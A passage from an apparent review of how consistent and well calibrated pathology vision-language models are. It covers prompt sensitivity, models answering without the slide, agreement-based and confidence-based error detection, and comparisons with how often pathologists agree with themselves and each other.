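| PLIP | 1 / 46 | 0 / 17 | 0 / 22 | 20 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 85 |
| QuiltNet | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 18 | 0 / 1 |

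Many of these figures are lower than random guessing would produce. With two possible diagnoses, five random guesses all match 6% of the time and four all match 12.5% of the time. QuiltNet's result for metastases shows how a model can be less consistent than chance. Its accuracy with the four styles was 40, 40, 60 and 40%. Together with the paper's agreement statistic, these figures imply that QuiltNet put every slide in one class with three of the styles and in the opposite class with the other.

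High consistency does not necessarily mean high accuracy. PathGen-CLIP's diagnosis stayed the same across all four question styles for 97% of the same slides, but its accuracy was only 60 to 63%. Assigning every slide to the larger class would give 60% accuracy.

No length or style of wording suited every model. When judging the extent of metastases, CONCH scored 12% with keywords, 17% with one sentence, 67% with a longer description and 46% with a clinical one. KEEP scored 16%, 64%, 24% and 8% with the same four versions, in the same order. Calling every slide free of cancer would score about 64%, only about 3 percentage points below the best of these results.

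The models' poor accuracy probably explains much of their instability. In the metastasis task, the correct description's average similarity was within 0.008 of the best wrong description's for all nine models, so a small shift could change the diagnosis. The models also work on patches, which the researchers had to combine to diagnose whole slides. In the main results, the wording of a description influenced which patches counted, but this did not cause the instability, which persisted when the researchers averaged all the patches instead.

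Some of the paraphrases are not strict synonyms either. "Isolated tumor cells in lymph node" and "Minimal nodal tumor burden less than 200 tumor cells" refer to the same category, but recognising that takes specialist knowledge. PathLang therefore shows that these models fail with descriptions a pathologist would accept, but it does not separately measure the effect of trivial changes in wording.

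In *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?*, Al Majzoub, Malik and colleagues (2025) kept the name of each tissue type and varied only the words around it, in ten ways. CONCH's balanced accuracy, which gives each tissue type equal weight, was 67% with captions such as "a photomicrograph showing adipose tissue" and 40% with captions such as "presence of adipose tissue". QuiltNet's accuracy varied least, by 7 percentage points.

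The choice of caption can also change which model scores higher. CONCH beat PLIP 67% to 60% with "a photomicrograph showing", but lost 42% to 65% with "a histopathological photograph of". A published ranking based on one caption may therefore depend as much on the caption as on the models.

### Stain and magnification

Some changes to an image should not affect the diagnosis. The same tissue can look pinker or bluer depending on how a laboratory prepared it, and software can adjust the colours to a common standard, a step called stain normalisation. Al Majzoub and colleagues compared normalised and unnormalised patches from the same colorectal slides. The contrastive models were generally less accurate without normalisation, by 2% for BiomedCLIP and up to 12% for one version of MI-Zero. The researchers suggest that the models had learned mostly from normalised images.

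Each condition was tested on a separate random sample of 18,000 patches, and only accuracy was reported, so more answers may depend on the stain than the fall in accuracy suggests.

Magnification affects what the image shows, so a different answer at a different magnification can be reasonable. The pathologist the researchers consulted considered 40× the most convenient magnification for grading cancer, but the models tended to do better at 10×. The models' accuracy in identifying breast tumour subtypes fell as magnification rose.

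### Answering without the slide

Zhang and colleagues tested whether generative models need the tissue at all. They gave 1,227 multiple-choice questions to SlideChat and WSI-LLaVA, another whole-slide assistant, then changed one part of the input at a time.

| Change to the input | What should happen if the answer depends on the tissue | SlideChat | WSI-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slide | Accuracy falls sharply | No measurable change | Fell by a few points |
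| A slide that does not match the question | Accuracy falls sharply | No measurable change | Small fall |
| Options moved to different letters | Accuracy stays the same | Fell | Fell |
| Correct option replaced by "none of the above" | The model chooses "none of the above" | Fell below 40.7% | Fell steeply |

A model that normally receives a slide may do badly without one just because the input is unusual. Substituting a mismatched slide helps check for this, because the input keeps its normal form but contains the wrong evidence. Even a perfect model would score above zero on this test, because the substitute slide sometimes has the same correct answer.

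Reordering the answer options tests whether the model relies on their letters. The correct answers were unevenly distributed across the letters, and always choosing the most common one would score 40.7%. A model that has learned this pattern loses accuracy when the correct answers move to different letters.

The last test removes the correct diagnosis from the list. SlideChat and WSI-LLaVA often chose one of the remaining wrong diagnoses instead of rejecting them all. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from having few training examples with "none of the above" as an option, so this test is weaker evidence than the mismatched-slide test about whether answers depend on the tissue.

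SlideChat scored 74.82% with the slide and 74.41% without it, a difference of five questions. Before the extra training, its language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 43.52% without the slide, only slightly above the score for always choosing the most common answer letter. The training therefore raised the score without the slide by about 31 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain to regularities in the training questions. For example, if most training questions about a certain tumour had the answer "moderately differentiated", a model could learn to give that answer without looking at the slide.

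Zhang and colleagues found that the slide did not make SlideChat more accurate. They do not report how many individual answers changed, so the slide may still have changed some answers. The result also covers only multiple-choice questions, and a model may use the slide more when it writes a free-text diagnosis.

Other models also score well without images. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) gives average scores on several sets of pathology questions with the images left out. Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.5%, GPT-5.4 46.9%, and the pathology models PathGen-LLaVA and Patho-R1 scored 48.0% and 43.8%. All four were far above chance. According to the paper, images can still help, and the benefit varies between models and question sets.

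*MIRAGE* (2026) proposes dividing a model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them. SlideChat's ratio would be 0.99. The paper tested four general-purpose models on six benchmarks, including one with microscopy images, and in every case the model kept more than half of its accuracy without the images. The ratio does not correct for guessing. On four-option questions, a model that scored 50% with images and guessed at random without them would have a ratio of 0.5, even if it had learned no shortcuts.

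According to *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, a model can answer correctly without the image because it saw the test material during training or because it has learned which diagnosis is most common for that kind of question. The paper argues that a model that uses visual evidence should do better with the whole slide than with a blank image, and better still with only the diseased area. SlideChat does no better with the whole slide than with a blank image.

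A model should also answer "unsure" when the evidence is missing. Khoramfar and colleagues removed every MRI slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. A neuroradiologist who checked 30 of these reduced scans answered "unsure" every time. MedGemma still named a type of tumour for 76% of patients on one type of scan and 28% on the other. GPT-5.4 did so for 27% and 10%. Its rates fell to 20% and 2% when the researchers explicitly told it to answer "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient.

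### Why wording stability can mislead

A model that ignores the image, like the imaginary one that calls every breast image invasive carcinoma, is unlikely to change its answer when a paraphrase keeps the meaning. SlideChat fits this pattern. It was the most stable under rewording of the four models Zhang and colleagues tested, and it was no less accurate without the slide. A model that uses the image may be less stable on borderline tissue, where a few words can change the answer. Stability under rewording is therefore a strength only if the tissue also affects the answers, and checking whether answers agree across paraphrases can be a poor way to detect unreliable answers from a model that ignores the slide.

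Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much answers depended on the wording and on the image, using 2,499 questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. They reworded each question, and they also replaced the X-ray with either a blank grey image or another patient's X-ray.

| Model | Answer changed after rewording | Same answer with a blank image | Answer changed with another patient's X-ray |
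|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma 27B was the most stable under rewording and the least affected by the image. The researchers suggest a trade-off between stability and sensitivity to the image, but three models are too few to establish one. CheXagent was the least stable, yet the image affected it less than it affected MedGemma 4B. In the paper's main results for X-rays from the same hospital, MedGemma 4B was more stable than MedGemma 27B, with a flip rate of 6.7% compared with 10.6%.

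The figures for blank and swapped images also need a baseline. Suppose the correct answer to 85% of the questions is "no". A perfect model that answered "no" to every blank image would give the same answer with and without the X-ray 85% of the time, the same rate as MedGemma 27B. If each X-ray were swapped for one from another patient chosen at random, the perfect model's answer would change only about 26% of the time, because the correct answer for both patients would usually be "no".

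A stricter test would use only pairs of images with different correct answers. For example, a tester could replace a benign patch with a malignant one and keep the question the same, so an unchanged answer would be wrong for one of the two patches. *EviPathBench* (2026) uses a related design in 10,284 questions. In each, the model receives a finding written by a pathologist and four tissue images, and has to pick the image that matches. The text doesn't indicate which image is correct, so a model that ignored the images would get about 25% right.

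## Does agreement between answers show that a diagnosis is right?

The argument for relying on agreement is that a model able to recognise a tumour should name it every time, whereas one that is guessing should name different tumours on different runs. A laboratory could therefore ask the same question several times, accept the diagnosis if the answers match, and send the case to a pathologist if they don't. It would not need to know the correct diagnosis or have access to the model's internal scores.

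The argument fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because agreement favours the diagnosis the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. In the earlier example of a breast patch, the model gave invasive carcinoma a probability of 0.67, carcinoma in situ 0.24 and a benign change 0.09. Three independent answers all match 31% of the time, and in 95% of those cases the shared answer is invasive carcinoma. A unanimous answer is therefore more likely to be right than a single one if the tissue shows invasive carcinoma (95% compared with 67%), but less likely to be right if it shows carcinoma in situ (5% compared with 24%).

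Over many cases, how well agreement predicts a correct diagnosis depends on how many of a model's errors are guesses. The table compares two imaginary models that each give five answers for each of 100 biopsies.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies it always gets right | 60 | 60 |
| Biopsies where it picks one of four diagnoses at random | 35 | 5 |
| Biopsies where it always gives the same wrong diagnosis | 5 | 35 |
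| Accuracy of a single answer | 69% | 61% |
| Accuracy when all five answers match | 92% | 63% |

Unanimous answers are a good sign that the diagnosis is right when they come from model A, but almost no evidence of it when they come from model B. Asking model B 50 times would not help, because extra repeats reveal only which answers are guesses.

Real models can be close to model B. At temperature 0, MedGemma gave the same label to 97% and 100% of the colon patches it saw twice, but only about two in five of its labels were right. Random sampling adds variation, but often not enough to bring agreement down to the level of accuracy. In the radiology test by Byun and colleagues, average agreement among the 20 sampled answers exceeded accuracy in all eight models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, average agreement was 94% and accuracy was 61%. Even if its correct answers agreed perfectly, its wrong answers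 would still average 86% agreement. The largest Qwen model had the same gap between agreement and accuracy as the smallest, 30 percentage points.

### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a model to state its confidence takes less computation than checking whether several answers agree. In a paper published in November 2026, Sinhal and colleagues compared the two methods on colorectal tissue, using MedGemma 27B and its general-purpose base, Gemma 3 27B. The first of their two collections had 10,004 patches from 86 slides, and the second had 7,180 patches from 25 slides of other patients. For each patch, they asked the model for one of nine tissue types, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a sentence of reasoning.

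MedGemma correctly labelled 40.6% of the images in the first collection and 35.2% in the second, while Gemma 3 correctly labelled 35.5% and 30.9%. The images don't explain this low accuracy, since a small conventional image classifier trained on this task labelled 91.1% of the second collection correctly. Sinhal and colleagues say that neither language model is accurate enough to use. They also wanted to know whether the models were more confident when their answers were right.

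MedGemma's confidence did not indicate whether its answers were right. The model gave 96% of the patches the same confidence, 95 out of 100. Its average confidence was 95 or 96 for each of the five tissue types it named most often, although the share of correct labels ranged from 23% to 68%. When one version of the prompt told MedGemma to lower its confidence for ambiguous images, the average fell only from 95.2 to 95.1.

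The researchers used the AUROC to measure how often a correct answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. Confidence that is no better than chance at separating the two scores 0.5. MedGemma scored 0.499 and 0.528 on the two collections. Gemma 3 used nine different confidence values and scored 0.698 and 0.709. Its confidence was still far too high, mostly between 70 and 95, but it ranked the answers better than chance.

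The experiment can't show that medical training damaged the model's confidence, because the exact model versions are unknown and may have differed in other ways.

MedGemma's internal scores were not a reliable substitute. On samples of about 2,000 patches from each collection, the researchers also recorded the probability of each label's first token. In the second collection, MedGemma labeled 57.5% of the patches smooth muscle with an average probability of 0.94, but only 13% of those labels were right. Ranking answers by this probability put many wrong ones at the top.

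### Agreement across five prompts

Sinhal and colleagues then tested agreement. They took 1,800 patches from each collection and gave MedGemma five prompts for every patch:

- the original prompt
- the original with an instruction to look at the architecture of the tissue
- a restructured prompt with reasoning steps, a reordered list of tissue types and rules for telling similar types apart
- the original with a note that the tissue came from colorectal surgery
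- the original with the instruction to lower confidence when the image was ambiguous

MedGemma answered each prompt once at temperature 0, so the experiment measures agreement when the instructions change, not repeatability. Most of the instruction changes go beyond rewording. The researchers chose the patches so that the sample included many right and wrong answers, then weighted the results to represent the full collections.

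All five answers matched for 10.8% of patches in the first collection, and 78.1% of those labels were right. In the second collection, the figures were 11.5% and 76.4%. When no label received more than two of the five votes, the most common one was right only 17.6% of the time in the first collection and 26.0% in the second. Labels were clearly more likely to be right when the answers agreed, but more than a fifth of the unanimous labels were wrong, and nearly nine in ten patches had no unanimous label.

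The researchers compared signals by simulating selective prediction, which accepts the answers that score highest on a signal and refers the rest to a specialist. They calculated the accuracy of the accepted answers at every referral rate from 0 to 99% and averaged the results. Referring patches at random doesn't change the expected accuracy, so a signal's value is how much it improves accuracy over random referral.

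The maximum possible improvement depends on the model's accuracy, a. A perfect signal would send away all the wrong answers first. After a share b had gone, the accuracy of the remaining answers would be a / (1 − b), until it reached 100% at b = 1 − a. The average over all shares is

a − a ln a

For an accuracy of 0.40, this is 0.77, so a perfect signal would gain about 0.37. The table shows what the real signals gained.

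| Signal | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, stated confidence | +0.114 | +0.115 |
| MedGemma, stated confidence with the original prompt | −0.004 | +0.037 |
| MedGemma, average stated confidence over five prompts | +0.026 | +0.053 |
| MedGemma, agreement across five prompts | +0.123 | +0.106 |
| MedGemma, agreement without the restructured prompt | +0.033 | −0.005 |
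| MedGemma, agreement across five wordings | +0.100 | +0.054 |
| MedGemma, stated confidence with the restructured prompt | +0.112 | +0.141 |

Agreement across the five prompts achieved about a third of the possible gain, much more than MedGemma's stated confidence did with the original prompt.

Much of the average gain comes from sending most of the patches to a specialist, which is a practical weakness. If a laboratory sent 30% of the first collection to a specialist, accuracy on the remaining patches would rise from 40.0% to 45.4%. In the second collection, it would rise from 34.9% to less than 36%. Using Gemma 3's stated confidence gave larger improvements when 10 to 30% of patches went to a specialist (3.7 to 9.5 percentage points in the first collection and 3.1 to 8.8 in the second), and it needed one query per patch instead of five.

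### Why one prompt mattered so much

Most of the signal came from the restructured prompt. Without it, agreement gained only 0.033 on the first collection and nothing on the second. The other four prompts shared most of their text and probably led to many of the same errors. With the original prompt, MedGemma misidentified 90% of normal colon lining as smooth muscle. In a small pilot, two prompts with different instructions recognised normal lining far better, which suggests the original prompt caused much of this error. Small additions to that prompt would tend to leave the error in place, so the answers would agree even though they were wrong.

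The restructured prompt was the least accurate of the five, at about 27% on both collections. It helped because its answers tended to differ from those of the other prompts where the others were wrong. The confidence MedGemma stated under this prompt was also informative, with gains of 0.112 and 0.141. MedGemma's uninformative confidence therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. The researchers had chosen the original prompt for its accuracy, without looking at confidence.

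In a separate test that changed only the wording, MedGemma answered the original prompt and four paraphrases that kept the same instructions, tissue types and descriptions. The gain from agreement was 0.100 on the first collection and 0.054 on the second, so agreement can help without substantial changes to the instructions. The number of prompts mattered less than how they differed. Pooling the original five prompts with the four paraphrases gave a gain of 0.124 on the first collection, almost the same as those five alone, and only 0.062 on the second.

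### Does the agreement come from the tissue?

Answers can agree because the model is ignoring the image, as with SlideChat. Sinhal and colleagues therefore ran several controls on MedGemma, citing a study by Sadanandan and Behzadan in which a medical model kept its answer under paraphrasing in 98.5% of samples while barely using the image.

With no image, four of the five prompts always produced "normal colon mucosa" and the other always produced "colorectal adenocarcinoma". With a plain grey square, all five produced "background" with 100% confidence. This perfect agreement was meaningless because the square had no tissue to diagnose. But since each prompt gave a fixed answer when there was no tissue, differences in agreement between real patches must come from the images.

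The researchers also replaced the images for 360 patches with images of a different tissue type. MedGemma's answers matched its earlier labels for the substituted images 98.6% of the time, so it was responding to the image.

The last control shuffled the pixels of each patch, which keeps the colours but destroys the shapes of cells and glands. The most common answer became "background" for 98% of the patches, and accuracy fell to 10.8%. Selecting by agreement still gained 0.030 over random selection, so some of the signal came from colour alone.

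How much is unclear, because the team's older software sometimes misread an answer of "background" as "debris". The team had not kept the full text of the original answers, so it could not correct the misreadings. With the same software, the shuffled answers showed a gain of 0.066, more than half of the 0.123 for the real images. The misreadings probably produced some of that 0.066. The original 0.123 may also be too low, since correcting the software increased the gain in the test with substituted images.

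### How far the colon results reach

Patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and a scanner, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The 1,800 patches from the second collection came from only 25 slides, an average of 72 per slide. The public data do not record which patch came from which slide, so Sinhal and colleagues estimated how strongly patches on a slide would have to resemble each other to overturn each result. If m is the average number of patches per slide and ρ is the correlation between them, the confidence interval becomes wider by a factor of

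√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With m = 72, a correlation of 0.07 makes the interval 2.4 times wider. The evidence that agreement beat MedGemma's average stated confidence on the second collection would then no longer hold. By the same formula, the evidence that agreement beat random selection would hold up to a correlation of about 0.7. It is therefore much more certain that agreement carries some information than that it outperforms stated confidence.

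The task was also very different from making a diagnosis. The model labelled single patches of one organ, and no pathologist reviewed the patches that the simulation referred. A more accurate model, or one that made different kinds of errors, could give quite different results.

### Tests on other pathology questions

Two broader studies suggest that uncertainty measures work poorly on pathology images in general. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight measures on 12 models with multiple-choice questions about eight kinds of medical image, including 210 questions on histopathology. The tests included repeated sampling, in which each model answered ten times at a temperature of 0.6, for up to four orders of the answer options.

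The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered 69.3% of the MRI questions correctly but only 32.3% of the histopathology questions. On histopathology, none of the eight measures separated its right answers from its wrong ones well. The best AUROC was about 0.60, and could be off by about 0.08 either way because there were so few questions. Agreement between sampled answers did somewhat better over all image types, with an AUROC of 0.66 for this model, but only 0.56 for MedGemma 27B and 0.51 for MedGemma 4B.

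The measures tended to work best where the model was most accurate, so they were least reliable where a warning would have been most useful. This pattern was clear for the Qwen models but not for every model, and each correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on only eight kinds of image.

Fazla and colleagues also replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, but most models' answers did not become much more scattered, which suggests that scatter is not a dependable sign of error. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 42% to under 10%, while its answers became slightly more consistent.

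Agreement between Qwen2.5-VL-72B's answers was better at predicting whether a correct answer would stay correct after a small change to the question than at predicting whether an answer was correct. When the researchers added "None of the options is correct" as an extra wrong option, some of the model's correct answers became wrong. Disagreement among its answers to the original question predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.77.

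In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) asked how many answers a hospital could accept without review if at most 20% of them could be wrong. They tested nine confidence measures on five general-purpose models. For each measure, they used questions with known answers to look for a cut-off that would keep errors below 20% on similar new questions, with 95% confidence. The table shows the pooled results from all five models for radiology questions from the SLAKE dataset and pathology questions from the PATH-VQA dataset.

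| Confidence measure | Radiology: AUROC | Radiology: accepted | Pathology: AUROC | Pathology: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.66 | 11.5% | 0.65 | 0% |
| Average entropy of the token probabilities | 0.66 | 11.5% | 0.65 | 0% |
| Average confidence over ten paraphrases and the original | 0.63 | 3.6% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | 0.65 | 9.9% | 0.56 | 0% |
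| Stated confidence | 0.63 | 0% | 0.57 | 0% |
| Four classifiers trained on the model's internal states | 0.54–0.70 | 0–7.6% | 0.56–0.61 | 0% |

Under this rule, a hospital could not have accepted a single pathology answer, whichever measure it used. This is largely because the models got only 39.5% of the pathology questions right on average, so the hospital would need to find a group of answers with twice that accuracy. MedGemma's unanimous labels on colon patches would also have exceeded the 20% error limit, since 22% and 24% of them were wrong.

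Local data improved the result. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used 2,500 labelled pathology questions, half to train a new classifier and half to set the cut-off. The share of answers that could be accepted under a 20% error limit rose to 11.4%, and reached about 31% for the best single model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Under a 5% limit, no answers from any model could be accepted. The researchers stress that the 20% limit is an illustration, not a clinically acceptable error rate. A language model graded the answers.

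They also trained a classifier that saw only the text of the question. Its AUROC for predicting whether the models' pathology answers were right was 0.78, higher than that of any of the nine measures in the table, although the classifier had the advantage of local training data. A confidence score can therefore rank answers fairly well by reflecting only which kinds of question a model tends to get right, but a pathologist couldn't use such a score to tell that a particular slide is unusual.

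### Unanimous errors

A dentistry study shows what asking a model the same question repeatedly can and cannot detect. Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu (2026), in *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, gave three models written summaries of 105 patients with severe gum disease. The models received no images. They applied published rules to measurements that clinicians had already extracted, which is far easier than reading a slide. Each model staged every case in three separate sessions with identical instructions.

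Claude gave the same stage all three times in 92 cases, and that stage was wrong in 7 of them. In 12 cases, two of the three answers matched, and the majority answer was wrong in 7. In one case, Claude gave three different stages. If a clinic had reviewed only the 13 cases with any disagreement, it would have caught 8 of Claude's 15 errors.

Claude and Gemini understaged 14 cases between them. In all 14, the loss of gum attachment was just large enough for stage III, while the bone loss on the X-ray suggested a milder stage. The staging rules give priority to attachment loss, but the two models appear to have given more weight to the X-ray, an error they would often repeat if asked again. Similarly, in histology, GPT-4o repeatedly gave low scores to HER2-positive breast cancers.

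The table sets the dental results beside the colon results. The accuracy figures are for the most common answer.

| Model and task | Accuracy overall | Cases with unanimous answers | Accuracy when unanimous | Accuracy when not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, colon tissue, first collection | 40% | 11% | 78% | 35% |
| MedGemma, colon tissue, second collection | 35% | 12% | 76% | 30% |
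| Claude, gum disease | 86% | 88% | 92% | 38% |
| Gemini, gum disease | 96% | 86% | 99% | 80% |
| ChatGPT, gum disease | 99% | 100% | 99% | No such cases |

Accuracy was always lower when answers disagreed, but Gemini's majority answer was still right in 80% of the split cases, compared with about a third for MedGemma. ChatGPT never changed its answer, so repeating the question did not reveal its single error. The numbers for gum disease are also small, so although only 1 of Gemini's 90 unanimous answers was wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

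Having a model check its own work may not catch these errors either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten general-purpose models. Each model produced an answer or example to a given specification, then judged whether it met that specification. A model counted as consistent if its judgement matched what it had set out to produce. On a separate set of written clinical cases, the more consistent models reproduced more of the errors that physicians had confirmed in earlier model answers, even after adjustment for general performance.

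This kind of consistency is different from repeating a diagnosis, the cases contained no tissue images, and ten models are too few to establish a general pattern. Still, the result is plausible, because a model that applies a mistaken rule when it writes an answer may apply the same rule when it reviews the answer, and so approve the mistake.

### When disagreement is a useful warning

Disagreement between answers is most useful for finding errors when the model is right on most cases and its errors vary from one answer to the next. Gemini's results on gum disease come close to meeting these conditions. A clinic could have caught 3 of the 4 staging errors by reviewing only the 15 cases, out of 105, where Gemini's answers disagreed. When a model is usually wrong, as MedGemma was on colon tissue, its answers disagree on most cases, so reviewing only those cases would save little work compared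 with reviewing every case.

The errors a laboratory can detect also depend on how it repeats the question. Repeating an identical prompt at temperature 0 produces almost no disagreement, however accurate the model is. Sampling at a higher temperature reveals cases where diagnoses have similar probabilities, but not errors to which the model assigns a high probability. Changing the prompt can reveal some of those errors if the prompt is causing them, as the normal colon lining example suggests. None of these methods is likely to catch an error that comes from the model's training and appears under every prompt.

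Conflicting diagnoses give a pathologist reason to look at the case even if nobody has measured the model's accuracy. If all the answers agree, the model could be right or could be repeating a habitual mistake, and only a comparison with confirmed diagnoses can show how often each happens.

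## How consistent are pathologists?

Pathologists can also give conflicting diagnoses for the same tissue. Intra-reader agreement is the match between one pathologist's diagnoses when reading the same slide twice, and it corresponds to asking one model the same question again. Inter-reader agreement is the match between different pathologists' diagnoses, and it corresponds to comparing different models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Comparing a model's repeat runs with inter-reader agreement favors the model, because two pathologists differ in training and habits as well as in whatever varies from one day to the next.

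### Finding cancer in lymph nodes

In *PathoGaze1.0* (Thai, Li and colleagues, 2025), ten pathologists at one US hospital, from residents to specialists with more than ten years' experience, examined the same 60 H&E slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients. Forty-five of the slides contained cancer. The pathologists could move around each slide and zoom in without a time limit, and they rated it benign, atypical, neoplastic or malignant. Pairs of pathologists chose the same rating 75.7% of the time, and the mean kappa across all pairs was 0.555.

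Agreement was much higher when the metastases were larger. On normal slides and those with metastases wider than 2 mm, mean kappa was 0.77 and exact agreement was 87.1%. On normal slides and those with metastases between 0.2 and 2 mm, kappa was 0.38 and exact agreement was 73.3%.

The fall in kappa somewhat exaggerates the difference. Readers missed more than half of the small metastases, so "benign" made up a larger share of their ratings, which raised the agreement expected by chance. The published averages imply chance agreement of about 44% for the first group of slides and 57% for the second. If chance agreement had stayed at 44%, kappa would have fallen to about 0.52 instead of 0.38.

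Three of the slides contained only tiny clusters of cancer cells, no more than 0.2 mm across, and only 3 of the 30 readings of these slides were correct. On average, two readers must therefore have agreed on whether there was a tumour at least 80% of the time, nearly always because both had missed it. Eye tracking showed that some errors came from how readers searched the slides. One reader never looked directly at a metastasis 0.27 mm wide, and got the slide wrong.

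Eight of the pathologists returned 12 months later for a second experiment that included some slides they had already seen. They gave the same diagnosis as before in 57 of 70 cases (81.4%), with a mean kappa of 0.68. If the 70 cases are independent, the true rate could be from about 71 to 89%. Each pathologist's kappa is based on only about nine slides.

The set-up also differed between the two experiments, which may explain some of the 13 changed diagnoses. Pathologists marked the tumour and wrote down their reasons only in the first experiment. The second had no "neoplastic" option, so a pathologist who had chosen it the first time could not choose it again.

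### Breast biopsies

For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) recruited 115 pathologists from eight US states. Each read 60 of 240 biopsies, with one H&E slide per case. Three breast specialists had already read all 240 independently, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each. The participants matched the reference in 75.3% of their 6,900 readings. The table also shows how often the specialists' own first readings matched the diagnosis they later agreed on.

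| Reference diagnosis | Biopsies | Participants matched it | Specialists' first readings matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia (abnormal growth that is not yet cancer) | 72 | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 73 | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 23 | 96% | 97% |

These figures measure agreement with a reference, which is closer to accuracy than to agreement between participants. The paper gives the individual diagnoses for a few biopsies, and participants sometimes disagreed widely. For one biopsy with a reference diagnosis of atypia, 13 of 27 pathologists diagnosed atypia, 9 called it benign and 5 diagnosed carcinoma in situ. Two picked at random would agree 35% of the time. For one invasive cancer, 28 of 29 gave the same diagnosis, so two picked at random would agree 93% of the time.

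### The same skin biopsies, eight months later

The largest of these tests of repeated diagnosis used moles and melanomas. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues gave 187 pathologists 48 skin biopsies each, from a total of 240. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read glass slides of the same cases in a different order, without being told they had seen them before. They chose from 56 diagnostic terms, which the researchers grouped into five classes by the treatment each term would lead to.

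| Class | Same pathologist, second reading | Two different pathologists | Matched an expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: harmless or mildly atypical mole | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II: moderately atypical mole | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III: severely atypical mole or melanoma in situ | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 72% |
| All | 67% | 55% | 52% |

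The first two columns of percentages group cases by the class assigned in the first reading, and the last column groups them by the panel's diagnosis. Average kappa was 0.57 when the same pathologist read the cases twice and 0.42 when two different pathologists read them.

On a second reading of the same cases, a pathologist changed the class of 33%, while two pathologists disagreed on 45%. Much of the disagreement between pathologists may therefore come from borderline tissue that one pathologist would also classify differently on another day, and less from lasting differences of opinion.

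About 70% of the changes were to a neighbouring class, such as from II to III. When the same data are used only to judge whether the biopsy shows invasive melanoma, agreement is 88% for one pathologist reading twice and 83% for two pathologists. Even a change to a neighbouring class can affect the patient, because a surgeon would remove at least 1 cm of skin around a class IV lesion but less around a class III lesion.

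### A narrower task, after training

Agreement was higher in a study of PD-L1, a protein that pathologists detect in lung cancer with an antibody stain. The percentage of tumour cells that stain helps doctors decide whether to use the drug pembrolizumab, with cut-offs at 1% and 50%. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) reports results from courses that 751 pathologists attended in 2016 and 2017.

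On the two-day courses, pathologists scored the same 15 cases on both days, with the slides relabeled for the second. The two scores fell on the same side of the 1% cut-off in 95.9% of 4,441 pairs (kappa 0.87) and on the same side of the 50% cut-off in 91.4% (kappa 0.83).

A pathologist who wrote 10% on the first day and 40% on the second would count as consistent at both cut-offs, so the percentages themselves may have varied much more. The readers had also just learned a standard scoring method, and their two readings were only a day apart. Bänfer and colleagues also report "inter-reader" agreement of 95.6% and 87.3%, but these figures compare each participant with an expert consensus score, not with other participants.

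### Comparing people with models

A pathologist who reads a slide a second time may remember it, which would raise agreement, whereas a model can be asked again in a new session with no trace of its first answer. *Validation of digital microscopy*, a review of studies that compare digital slides with glass ones, describes gaps of a few days to many months between readings and recommends a gap long enough to minimize recall. The PD-L1 courses had a one-day gap, so their results are a best case for pathologists' consistency.

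A long gap between readings makes pathologists less likely to remember the cases, but it also gives them time to gain experience or shift their standards. Rereading cases after 12 months is therefore more like retesting a model after an update, such as the repeat test of GPT-4 after six months, than like running it five times in quick succession. No human study is exactly equivalent to the quick repeats.

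People and models also received different material. The lymph node readers had to find the cancer on a whole slide, whereas models in the repeat tests received images or patches that someone had already selected. Giving pathologists the same selected images would remove search errors and probably raise their agreement. In the breast and skin studies, the pathologists had only one slide per case and could not order further stains or ask a colleague, both of which they could do in normal practice.

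The mix of cases also has a large effect. *Independent Multicentre Validation of the ‘Six‐Point’ Model for Malignant Transformation Risk* reports how often pathologists agreed about abnormal features in the lining of the mouth. For unusually dark cell nuclei, they agreed completely on 91% of cases, with a kappa of 0.33. In an earlier study of the same feature, pathologists agreed completely on 49% of cases, with a kappa of 0.32. The kappas are almost equal, as Haiku's and Grok's were on the breast images, but Gwet's AC1 was 0.94 in the newer study and 0.32 in the older one.

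Raw agreement also depends on the mix of cases. Only 10% of the skin biopsies in the 2017 study were class I, compared with 83% in the health-plan records that the researchers used to represent normal practice. Reweighting the results to that mix raises agreement with the expert panel from 52% to 83%, with no change in the pathologists' skill. Gemini's kappa of 0.97 on breast images therefore does not show that it was more consistent than the lymph node readers, whose kappa was 0.68. A fair comparison would require the same cases, the same answer options and comparable repeats.

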